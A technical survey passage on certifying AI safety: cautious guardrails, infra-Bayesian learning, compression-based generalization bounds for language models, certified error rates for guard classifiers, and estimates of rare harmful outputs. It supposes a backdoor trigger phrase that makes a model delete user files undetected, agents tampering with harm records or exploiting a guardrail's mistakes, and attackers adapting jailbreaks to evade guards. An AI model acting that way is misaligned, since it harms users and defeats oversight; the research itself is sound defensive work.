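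These guardrails were tested on a simulated ten-armed bandit. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. Any reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. The guardrail starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the results depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were rare. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over all theories but has no such guarantee.

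For 99% confidence in this experiment, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1 in 100,000, and at values that small the guardrail blocks almost everything. With larger values, the guardrail looked safer than it was, because it overestimated harm for most actions but usually underestimated it when an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The theorem does help with one hard problem. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. No data can distinguish the two while the records are accurate. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories plausible until the records first go wrong. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

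The hidden list in the bandit experiment was always one of the 1,024 possibilities, so the experiment does not show what happens when the truth is missing. In the update example, the most cautious theory puts the risk of a major update at 20%, so no choice of $\alpha$ can produce a higher estimate, even if the true risk is 50%. A guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 25% would let every major update through. One open problem listed by Bengio and colleagues is how to work with partial theories, so that no single model has to describe everything correctly.

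### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that can predict some things and leave others unspecified. Formally, a hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in that set.

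*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the idea with two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People usually pay less for a bet on the unknown urn, whichever colour they bet on. A single probability of red cannot explain this, because the chances of red and black must add up to one. If a person allows any chance of red between 40% and 60%, a bet that pays $100 on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn.

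In the update example, the designer could use hypotheses that give a failure rate for minor updates and leave the rate for major ones unspecified. The hypothesis that 1% of minor updates fail is then true but incomplete. In the worst case every major update fails, so an agent that adopts this hypothesis installs only the minor ones.

The drawback is a weaker kind of regret, which compares the agent's reward with the amount that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in the worst case. If major updates were in fact harmless, the agent would lose their benefits forever without incurring any regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that this changes if the class also contains a more informative hypothesis that is true, because low regret then requires the agent to match the higher guarantee.

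Their main example is an MDP in which each state and action has a convex set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. At every step an adversary picks any distribution from the set, and may take the whole history into account. This allows for non-stationarity that the hypothesis does not describe, such as people changing their behaviour in response to a household robot. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, some algorithm achieves, up to constants and logarithms,

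$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\,T}$$

The bound assumes that the agent can observe the state, that every episode begins in the same state, and that rewards are scaled so that the total an agent can guarantee per episode is at most 1. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the bound falls below 0.1 per episode after about 100 billion episodes.

Realizability is still required, but it is much easier to satisfy. The class contains a hypothesis that allows any outcome, so at least one hypothesis is always true. But that hypothesis guarantees only a reward of zero, so the bound is informative only if the class also contains a true hypothesis that makes useful predictions.

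The worst-case rule does not make an agent safe while it is learning. Kosoy's algorithm for bandits assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it chooses optimistically among the hypotheses that still fit the data, following the one with the highest guaranteed reward. If the class includes the hypothesis that major updates are harmless, the algorithm will install some to test it. Cohen and Hutter's agent would assume that major updates are harmful until its mentor had shown otherwise. Bandit and episodic settings limit the damage that such experiments can do, but these theorems do not apply to an agent that can ruin its only episode.

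These bounds also depend on the form of the hypotheses. Kosoy's bandit theorem gives regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds when each hypothesis fixes certain averages exactly, such as the total number of car trips from a neighbourhood, while leaving their destinations open. Safety claims are often inequalities, for example that an action causes harm at most 2% of the time. Kosoy shows that a simple family of inequalities can force regret of order $N^{(d-3)/(d-1)}$ over $N$ rounds in $d$ dimensions. With 100 dimensions the exponent is 0.98, so regret grows almost linearly.

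Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Kosoy and Pathak have since investigated when an efficient one exists. They found a linear class of bandits that an agent can learn in polynomial time with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved the bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. The result requires the possible outcomes to form a ball. If they form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite number of outcomes, the problem becomes NP-hard. Researchers have also begun to build such agents, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements them in a finite setting.

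### Does a pretrained network have hypotheses?

All of these agents keep an explicit class of hypotheses. A pretrained network's possible weights also form a hypothesis class, for predicting text, but training produces one setting of the weights rather than probabilities for many. No part of the network is labelled as its second most plausible theory of the world, so a pessimistic planner or a guardrail can't look it up.

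Kosoy claims that the regret of deep reinforcement learning vanishes relative to some natural prior. This claim does not require an explicit list of hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offers a guess that the prior would favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough for sophisticated models of the world, and include only hypotheses for which a good plan is feasible to compute. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, may already be learning algorithms for such a prior. Kosoy finds some support for this in a theorem that three-layer networks can learn anything that a similar network with smooth activations can express. But the theorem covers learning from a fixed set of data, not an agent whose actions change what it sees.

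The claim is hard to test until someone describes the prior. Leike and Hutter's construction can make AIXI follow almost any policy, so being optimal under some prior barely constrains behaviour. The word "natural" has to exclude such cases, and nobody has said exactly how. Even a good description of the prior would not establish realizability. A network that has learned to favour simple and tractable hypotheses still meets people and other networks at least as complicated as itself. It could settle on the least bad of its hypotheses, as the update agent did, without anyone being able to see the alternatives.

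Bengio and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of training a network specifically to estimate how probable different theories are. A guardrail could then consult these estimates. But the theorem assumes exact probabilities, and a trained network only approximates them. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes, for example by proposing harmful actions that it wrongly rates as safe.

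## Generalization bounds for pretrained language models

To bound how well a pretrained network predicts new text, the analyst supplies a hypothesis class, which is the set of all networks that training could have produced. The network itself does not store a list of hypotheses, and the bound does not require one. This set is so large that the standard correction for its size makes the bound useless. For GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, the correction adds about 930 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, even with eight million training documents.

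Bounds based on classical measures of a class's complexity, such as the VC dimension, are also too loose to be useful for large networks. A large network can fit even randomly labelled training data, so its class includes weight settings that fit the training data perfectly but get new cases wrong. A bound that allows the same gap between training error and error on new cases for every network in the class must make that gap large enough to cover these settings.

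### Paying for compressed size

The remedy is to give simpler models less slack. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns each model $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Let the loss lie in a range of width $\Delta$, and let $m$ be the number of independent training examples. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true risk $R(h)$ exceeds the training risk $\hat R(h)$ by more than $s$ to $e^{-2ms^2/\Delta^2}$. The analyst allots model $h$ the share $P(h)\,\delta$ of the total failure probability $\delta$, sets the two equal and solves for $s$. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

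$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

Because the inequality holds for all models at once, the developer can choose $h$ after seeing the data, by any training method.

The analyst can set the prior $P(h)$ to roughly $2^{-C(h)}$, where $C(h)$ is the number of bits a fixed compression scheme uses to store the model. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C(h)\ln 2$ plus a small term, $2\ln C(h)$, for marking where the file ends. Because there are few short files, one of them is unlikely to fit millions of documents by luck. The network's random starting weights add almost nothing to the file size, because a short seed regenerates them. With eight million documents, keeping the slack to 30 percentage points requires a compressed model of at most about 260 kilobytes, nearly a thousand times smaller than GPT-2 small at 16 bits per parameter.

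### Documents as examples

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) achieved compression of this order by training GPT-2 models from scratch in a restricted form. Their method, SubLoRA, describes all changes to the starting weights with a much shorter list of numbers, trains only that list, and rounds each number to one of a few levels. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. They also had to cap the loss, which is infinite if a model gives the correct token a probability of zero, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

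The table gives their results for GPT-2 small. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong.

| | SubLoRA model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on top-1 error | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound on top-100 error | 58.34% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Bound on loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on held-out text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | |

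These were the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but the top-1 bound guarantees only that the model's first guess is right at least 3.6% of the time. The SubLoRA model they cover often wrote ungrammatical text and was less useful in practice than the ordinary GPT-2, which predicted held-out text far better but had a vacuous bound.

The bounds depend on structure in language. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the words of each training sequence, the top-1 bound became vacuous. Models of up to 849 million parameters had bounds about as good as the small model's, which is evidence against the idea that larger models merely store more of their training text.

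### Tokens as examples

The training set in these experiments, OpenWebText, contains about nine billion tokens, over a thousand times as many tokens as documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count each token as an example although tokens are not independent. For each position in the text, take the model's expected loss on the next token, given everything before it, and subtract its loss on the token that actually came next. Given the earlier text, this difference averages zero. The differences behave like a gambler's results in a series of fair bets, where each stake may depend on earlier outcomes. The running total of such a series is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it strays in much the same way as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. Dividing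 up the failure probability as before gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(X_i)\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_h(x_i) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$, $x_i$ is the token that came next, $X_i$ is a fresh draw of that token, and $\ell_h$ is the model's loss. The number of examples, $m$, is now the number of tokens.

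With so many examples, the model needs much less compression. Lotfi and colleagues could use LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, in a ready-made version that stores each weight in about 2 bits. They measured its loss on Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Leaving out the tiny contribution of $\delta$, the square root is

$$\sqrt{\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 2\times \ln 2}{2\times 1.2\times 10^{12}}} \approx 0.20$$

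The slack is this figure times the range $\Delta$. Top-1 error has a range of 1, so its slack is 20 percentage points. For loss in bits per token, the range depends on the share of uniform guessing mixed into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a share of 10%, the range is about 18 bits, so the slack is about 3.6 bits.

| Model at 2 bits per weight | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on top-1 error |
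|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.55% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 4.54 | 49.10% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 56.24% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 6.40 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

All four bounds are far from vacuous, but they rank the models badly. The 70-billion-parameter model has a worse bound than the 7-billion-parameter model because its slack is 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller model. Without the slack, the larger model's error would be about 36% and the smaller model's would be 41%.

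The chat versions have looser bounds than the base models at both sizes. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Meta's fine-tuning also taught these models to decline dangerous requests, so the training that made them safer to release loosened their bounds.

### What the token theorem bounds

The left side of the token-level inequality keeps every context in the dataset fixed and redraws only the next token, so it does not cover any other context. After "The capital of France is", the redrawn token will almost always be "Paris", and a model that had memorised the sentence would do well. At the start of a new sentence, thousands of continuations are possible, so memorising one helps little.

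Lotfi and colleagues argue that open-ended positions are common enough that a low value requires real generalization. They used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of text, resampled tokens from it, and computed the loss of GPT-2 models on those tokens. This loss had a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other language tasks. The correlation is suggestive, but it rests on only four sizes of GPT-2, and larger models in one family tend to improve on every measure.

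A more convincing comparison is with a table of how often each token follows another, which has a bound of 10.5 bits per token on OpenWebText under the same theorem. The SubLoRA model's bound is 10.49, so that guarantee is no better than the table's. The ordinary GPT-2 small, compressed only by rounding its weights after training, has a bound of 7.6. It also writes fluently, and the sample that Lotfi and colleagues print is a news report about omega-3 fatty acids that quotes a researcher at the "Duke Center for Bioethomics and Bioengineering". A model can get a lower bound by predicting plausible next words, whether or not the statements they form are true.

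In some applications, users want predictions for fixed contexts. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, start from known sequences and ask a model which amino acid to put at a given position. For a small model trained on antibody sequences, the theorem bounds the top-1 error at 19.4%, compared with 96.6% for guessing.

The document-level theorem covers new documents, but only for drastically compressed models. Other researchers obtain bounds for new text by assuming more about how text is generated. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. In their experiments on short stories, a longer context lowered training loss more than it lowered test loss, so the gap between them widened. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization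 Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that a hidden context function shapes each document's word probabilities. They call their model of text a starting point, and it omits the fact that most tokens have almost no chance of appearing in any given position.

### Bounds that tighten with scale

For LLaMA2 at a fixed dataset size, the slack grew with the number of weights. But developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation increase the data along with the model, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for this case. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. In the earlier theorem, the slack grows with $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ times the whole range of the loss. The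 new theorem accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token, and its largest term grows with $\mathcal{C}$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ when $\mathcal{C}$ is well below 1.

Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, which makes $\mathcal{C}$ about 1/9. They measure loss in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The slack has four parts:

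- 1.2 nats from $\mathcal{C}$ times the loss of random guessing;
- 0.5 from capping the loss;
- 0.1 from rounding the weights;
- 0.03 from the variation of the loss.

The total is about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2. Random guessing has a loss of 11. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 14%, but under the guarantee this could be as low as about 2%. The bound improved with model size on Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public.

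The largest term shrinks further if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this, from an estimate of how much information a model absorbs during training. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a valid compression scheme with two networks, a teacher trained on real text and a student. At each step, the student generates numbered batches of text from a shared random seed. The scheme selects a batch so that the student in effect trains on a sample from the teacher, and the compressed file stores only the batch's number. Anyone with the seed and the numbers can replay the training and rebuild the student. When the student's predictions are already almost the same as the teacher's, nearly any batch will do, so the number is short.

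This takes about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer bits per parameter as models grow. At 1 bit, the largest term in the worked example falls from 1.2 nats to about 0.4. The resulting bounds are the tightest yet for language models with billions of parameters, and they are tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. If the trend continues, the upper limit on the gap between training and test loss will shrink towards zero as models grow. The scheme also detects memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its bound improved only until about the end of the first pass and then got worse.

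### Bounds for the model in use

The guarantee from requential coding applies only to the student, so a company that released the teacher would have no guarantee for its product. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, make the same objection to the LLaMA2 results, which hold for the rounded weights but not the original ones. They bound the error of unmodified image classifiers by dividing the possible inputs into regions and counting the training images in each. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, their upper bound on the error is 30%.

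In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) instead bound the original model's error by comparing the model with a simpler one that has a good bound. If the simpler model errs on at most 10% of cases and the two disagree on at most 5%, the original errs on at most 15%. Measuring disagreement requires fresh examples but no labels. They applied this method to a GPT-2 model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative.

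Testing a frozen model on fresh data is much simpler. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bound the loss of GPT-2 and Gemma-2B using the number of distinct features active inside the network, but concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model's loss would give a tighter bound. For top-1 error, 10,000 fresh documents give a slack of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for the bound on LLaMA2-70B, and the result covers new documents and the original weights. Compression bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why training on a finite dataset works than for certifying a finished model.

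These bounds can also cover quantities closer to what users care about than next-token loss. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a model after reinforcement learning in which a program checks its answers, for example by running unit tests. The paper takes the pretrained model as given, so only the change that reinforcement learning makes to its weights needs compressing. Because the model draws each token at random, the proof draws all the random numbers in advance, so that the prompt and the weights then determine the answer.

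Zhu and colleagues kept the change small by first training a teacher without a size limit and then training a student to imitate it through a tiny update. The size penalty was 7 to 8 percentage points in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, each with roughly half a million training problems. By their formula, that penalty corresponds to an update of about a kilobyte. Their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has four billion parameters. Across these three subjects and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

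These are the most informative of the 2026 bounds because they concern whether whole answers are correct. They hold only if the problems in deployment come from the same distribution as the training problems, and they exclude tools whose behaviour changes over time, such as live web services. The base model must also not depend on the training problems, which is hard to verify when the problems are public and its pretraining text may have included them. Nobody has shown that such a small update is enough for much larger models.

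### From prediction loss to harm

Compression bounds show that language models do more than repeat their training text. LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight takes up less than two gigabytes, about a thousandth of the space that Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens would need at 15 bits each. A file of that size cannot store the text, yet the theorem guarantees that the model's first guess at the next token is right more than half the time. An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues supports this. They trained GPT-2 models on random number sequences and on sequences that followed simple rules, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. Accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the rule-based ones. The bounds concern averages over the whole dataset, so a model can still recite some passages word for word.

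The same averaging makes the bounds almost useless for ruling out rare failures. With an error bound of 56%, a model could still get every token wrong in any kind of context that makes up less than half of the text. Even with a bound of 0.1%, it could get 1.2 billion of Amber's tokens wrong. Medical emergencies or requests about explosives could easily account for fewer tokens than that.

A model can also have low prediction loss and still cause harm in every single case. The web contains fraudulent emails, and a perfect predictor given the first half of one will complete it convincingly. Developers fine-tune models not to do this, and the LLaMA2 figures show that such fine-tuning can increase the loss.

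The token-level theorem does not cover adversarial prompts. Suppose someone alters LLaMA2-70B so that a certain twenty-word phrase, which occurs nowhere in Amber, makes it output a command that deletes the user's files. The altered model has the same loss as the original on every context in the dataset, so the left side of the inequality does not change. Describing the extra rule might take 1,000 bits on top of 140 billion, which changes the square root by less than a billionth. The two models therefore have practically the same certificate. A test on fresh documents would also miss the difference unless the phrase appeared in one of them.

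Agents add a further gap, since a coding agent that makes an unusual mistake must continue from a context that may not appear in any training document. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the quality of what a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text.

The inequality itself applies to any score with a limited range, so an analyst could replace next-token loss with a measure of harm if someone can label harmful outputs reliably. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the theory to models that classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe.

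## Certificates for safety classifiers and failure rates

The simplest certificate for a safety classifier, or for the model it guards, comes from testing the finished system. Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.2% for the same result, which is forty times looser.

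Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, and a system needs a much lower failure rate than that to be likely to pass. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a billion has only a 5% chance of passing, while a model with a rate of one in ten billion has a 74% chance.

The test results must also be judged. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a million, it will raise 3,000 false alarms over three billion tests, and people will have to check each one. If the judge always misses some kind of harm, a run with no flags is no evidence that the system avoids it. Ordinary use also includes few of the cases that worry developers most. If one request in ten million concerns a particular weapon, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of including one.

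### A guard adapted with 80 bits

Much more frequent errors, such as those of guard models, are easier to certify. A guard model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and labels them safe or unsafe. Developers often adapt a ready-made guard, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, to their own rules using labelled examples. These can be scarce, and holding some back for testing leaves fewer for training. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner use the same examples for training and for the certificate.

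They use a compression bound that, like that of Zhu and colleagues, counts only the bits needed to describe the change to the original model. That change can be tiny. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the steps are:

1. Freeze all eight billion weights and learn one number per layer. The number sets how far to shift that layer's weights in a direction chosen in advance.
2. Round each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor. At 2 bits per number, this takes 64 bits.
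3. Store the scale factor. A separate 16-bit factor for every layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576. One factor shared by all layers adds only 16, for a total of 80.

Marking where the description ends raises 80 bits to 91. With 792 training examples, the size of the smallest benchmark in the paper, the slack at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{91\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\times 792}} \approx 0.20$$

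or 20 percentage points. The 576-bit version would have a slack of 51 points. With 300,567 examples, the size of the largest benchmark, the two figures fall to 1.0 and 2.6 points. Lamb and colleagues use a more complicated formula that is on average about 1.5 points tighter than this one, and they also count the few bits that record the random seed and the chosen settings.

The table shows their results for this kind of adaptation. Each cell gives the error rate measured on separate test cases, followed by the certified upper bound, both in percent. The number of training examples is below each benchmark's name.

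| Guard model | Egida<br>792 | OpenAI Moderation<br>1,344 | Aegis 2.0<br>28,984 | BeaverTails<br>300,567 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8 / 36.7 | 15.8 / 25.8 | 17.7 / 18.6 | 16.8 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4 / 39.5 | 20.2 / 30.5 | 28.2 / 32.2 | 21.3 / 22.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3 / 36.1 | 14.9 / 29.8 | 13.9 / 22.7 | 16.5 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3 / 38.2 | 13.4 / 25.9 | 17.6 / 23.5 | 18.2 / 20.0 |
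| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 26.5 | 15.1 / 17.8 | 16.2 / 16.9 |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within two percentage points of the measured error, which is unusually tight for a theorem about a language model. On Egida, they are 19 to 24 points above it. The lowest bound in the table, 16.9%, still allows the guard to misclassify roughly one input in six.

The paper also certifies bounds on the error in the probabilities that the guards assign, which matter when a developer blocks everything above some threshold. It measures this error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the assigned probability of harm and the correct label of 0 or 1. A guard that always assigned 50% would score 0.25. The certified upper bounds on BeaverTails range from 0.129 to 0.160.

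The compression makes the guards less accurate. LoRA, a standard adaptation method that trains far more parameters, had error rates of 14.0% to 14.6% on BeaverTails, compared with 16.2% to 21.3% for the tiny adaptations. But a LoRA adaptation takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe, so its compression bound is vacuous even with 300,567 examples.

A developer with plenty of labelled data can certify a lower error rate by training the more accurate guard and testing it. The LoRA version of Llama Guard 3 8B erred on 14.0% of the 33,396 BeaverTails test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for picking the best of six versions, bounds its true error below 15%, compared with the 20.0% certified for the compressed version. Testing can give the tighter bound even when data is scarce. On the two smallest benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues found that holding out about 10% of the training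 data for testing was enough to beat the compression bounds. For Egida that is about 80 examples. Compression certificates are therefore most useful to a developer who can't spare that many examples, or who wants to know why a guard's accuracy carries over to new cases.

### What has to stay fixed

The certificate applies only if the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of users' prompts stay the same between certification and use. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, so those certificates describe how well a guard judges that model's responses. Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten open models, so its certificates hold for the mixture but not necessarily for each member. If the ten contributed equally, a guard could misjudge every response from one of them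 and still have an average error of 10%.

A certificate can cover attacks if they are part of the stream. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, and certificates computed from it cover new attempts drawn in the same way. They don't cover a user who studies the guard and keeps changing the attack until it works. Whenever the stream changes, the developer has to label a new sample and run the guard on it. Conformal methods, which calibrate a predictor on held-out data, have the same problem.

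The theorem also assumes the labels are correct. For Egida, five people labelled each response by majority vote. If 5% of the labels behind a 17% certificate were wrong, the guard's true error could be as high as 22%. Finally, the original guard must not have been trained on the certification examples, and Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap.

A text filter can check only part of what makes an agent's action safe. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot that a caregiver sends to check on three rooms. The plan is acceptable as text, but one room is closed for a clinical procedure, which no filter could detect before the robot's sensors report it. They propose separate certificates for the plan, the surroundings and the robot's movements. If each of the three checks has at least a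 99% probability of holding, the probability that all three hold is at least 97%. Estimating those probabilities from an agent's own records remains an open problem, because each step depends on the ones before it.

### Rare harmful outputs from a single prompt

Researchers can also measure risk in the model behind a filter. When a language model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

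Figures like the 74% depend heavily on the judge, which here is another trained model. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of requests look dangerous after 10,000 tries each.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 2,000 times more likely to give counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

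These estimates are not guarantees. They are correct on average over many runs, but a single run can miss a harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives and the unsafe version hardly ever does. Such an answer would have an enormous weight if it appeared. Blending the original model into the unsafe one at every token limits the weight, but with an equal blend the limit doubles with each token and reaches about $10^{30}$ after 100 tokens. Bounds that depend on the range of the weights, such as Hoeffding's, are then useless.

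*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of harm for a fixed prompt, model and choice of settings. The bounds account for the randomness of sampling but not for which prompts users will send. Only the lower bound is new, since the upper bound is the classical exact bound from ordinary sampling, which is related to the $3/n$ rule.

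It treats all possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching a point is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it. A checker, called the oracle, labels partial responses as harmful or harmless. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful, so the search can add its whole probability to a running total. That total never exceeds the true probability of harm, however little of the tree the search has covered.

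To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal state over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as a direction. The search favours probable branches whose internal state points in that direction. If the direction identifies harm poorly, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still valid.

In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle checked the output for three chemical names. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. At the standard sampling temperature, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 5.2%. The tree search proved a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. Together, these bounds imply that a billion uses of that prompt would produce between about 400 and 52 million harmful answers on average.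 Across all the experiments, the upper bounds were between 4% and 28%. Each experiment took about an hour on one H100, a data-centre chip, including the runs at several settings.

The guarantee is only as meaningful as the oracle's definition of harm. In another experiment, on breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, an answer counted as harmful if it named Scapy, a general-purpose networking package. A word list satisfies the rule that harmful text stays harmful as more text is added, but a more sensible judge might not, since an answer can repeat a dangerous claim and then refute it.

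A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in a revised version of *BEAVER*. Their method gives both a lower and an upper bound. It searches the same kind of tree, always extends the most probable unfinished response, and tracks how much probability belongs to harmful, harmless and unresolved responses. The true probability of harm is at least the harmful share and at most the harmful and unresolved shares combined. They prove that no other method can resolve every response above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

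In tests on private data leaks, insecure code and toxic text, BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method did. Wadhwa and colleagues also drew adversarial system prompts at random and checked each one. For every model and task they tried, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

Certifying a prompt as safe is harder when the answers are long. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 80%, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in $10^{20}$. A search would have to complete more than $10^{17}$ similar responses to cover even 1% of the total probability, and until then the upper bound stays close to 100%. Certification is much easier when the answers are short refusals, because a few wordings can account for most of the probability.

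A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a plan to infer failure rates from a network's weights without needing to observe any failures. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network on random inputs with less computation than sampling. Its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. Training creates structure that can make such an estimate badly wrong, and ARC doesn't yet know how to identify that structure in general. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs or on how to define the behaviour it wants. The estimates rest on heuristic assumptions, for example that certain quantities are independent, so even a working version would not provide a proof.

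### Policies that no algorithm can enforce exactly

More data and better training can reduce a guard's errors but may not be able to eliminate them. A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and nothing else. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that, for a model that can produce any finite string, such a guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks the rules.

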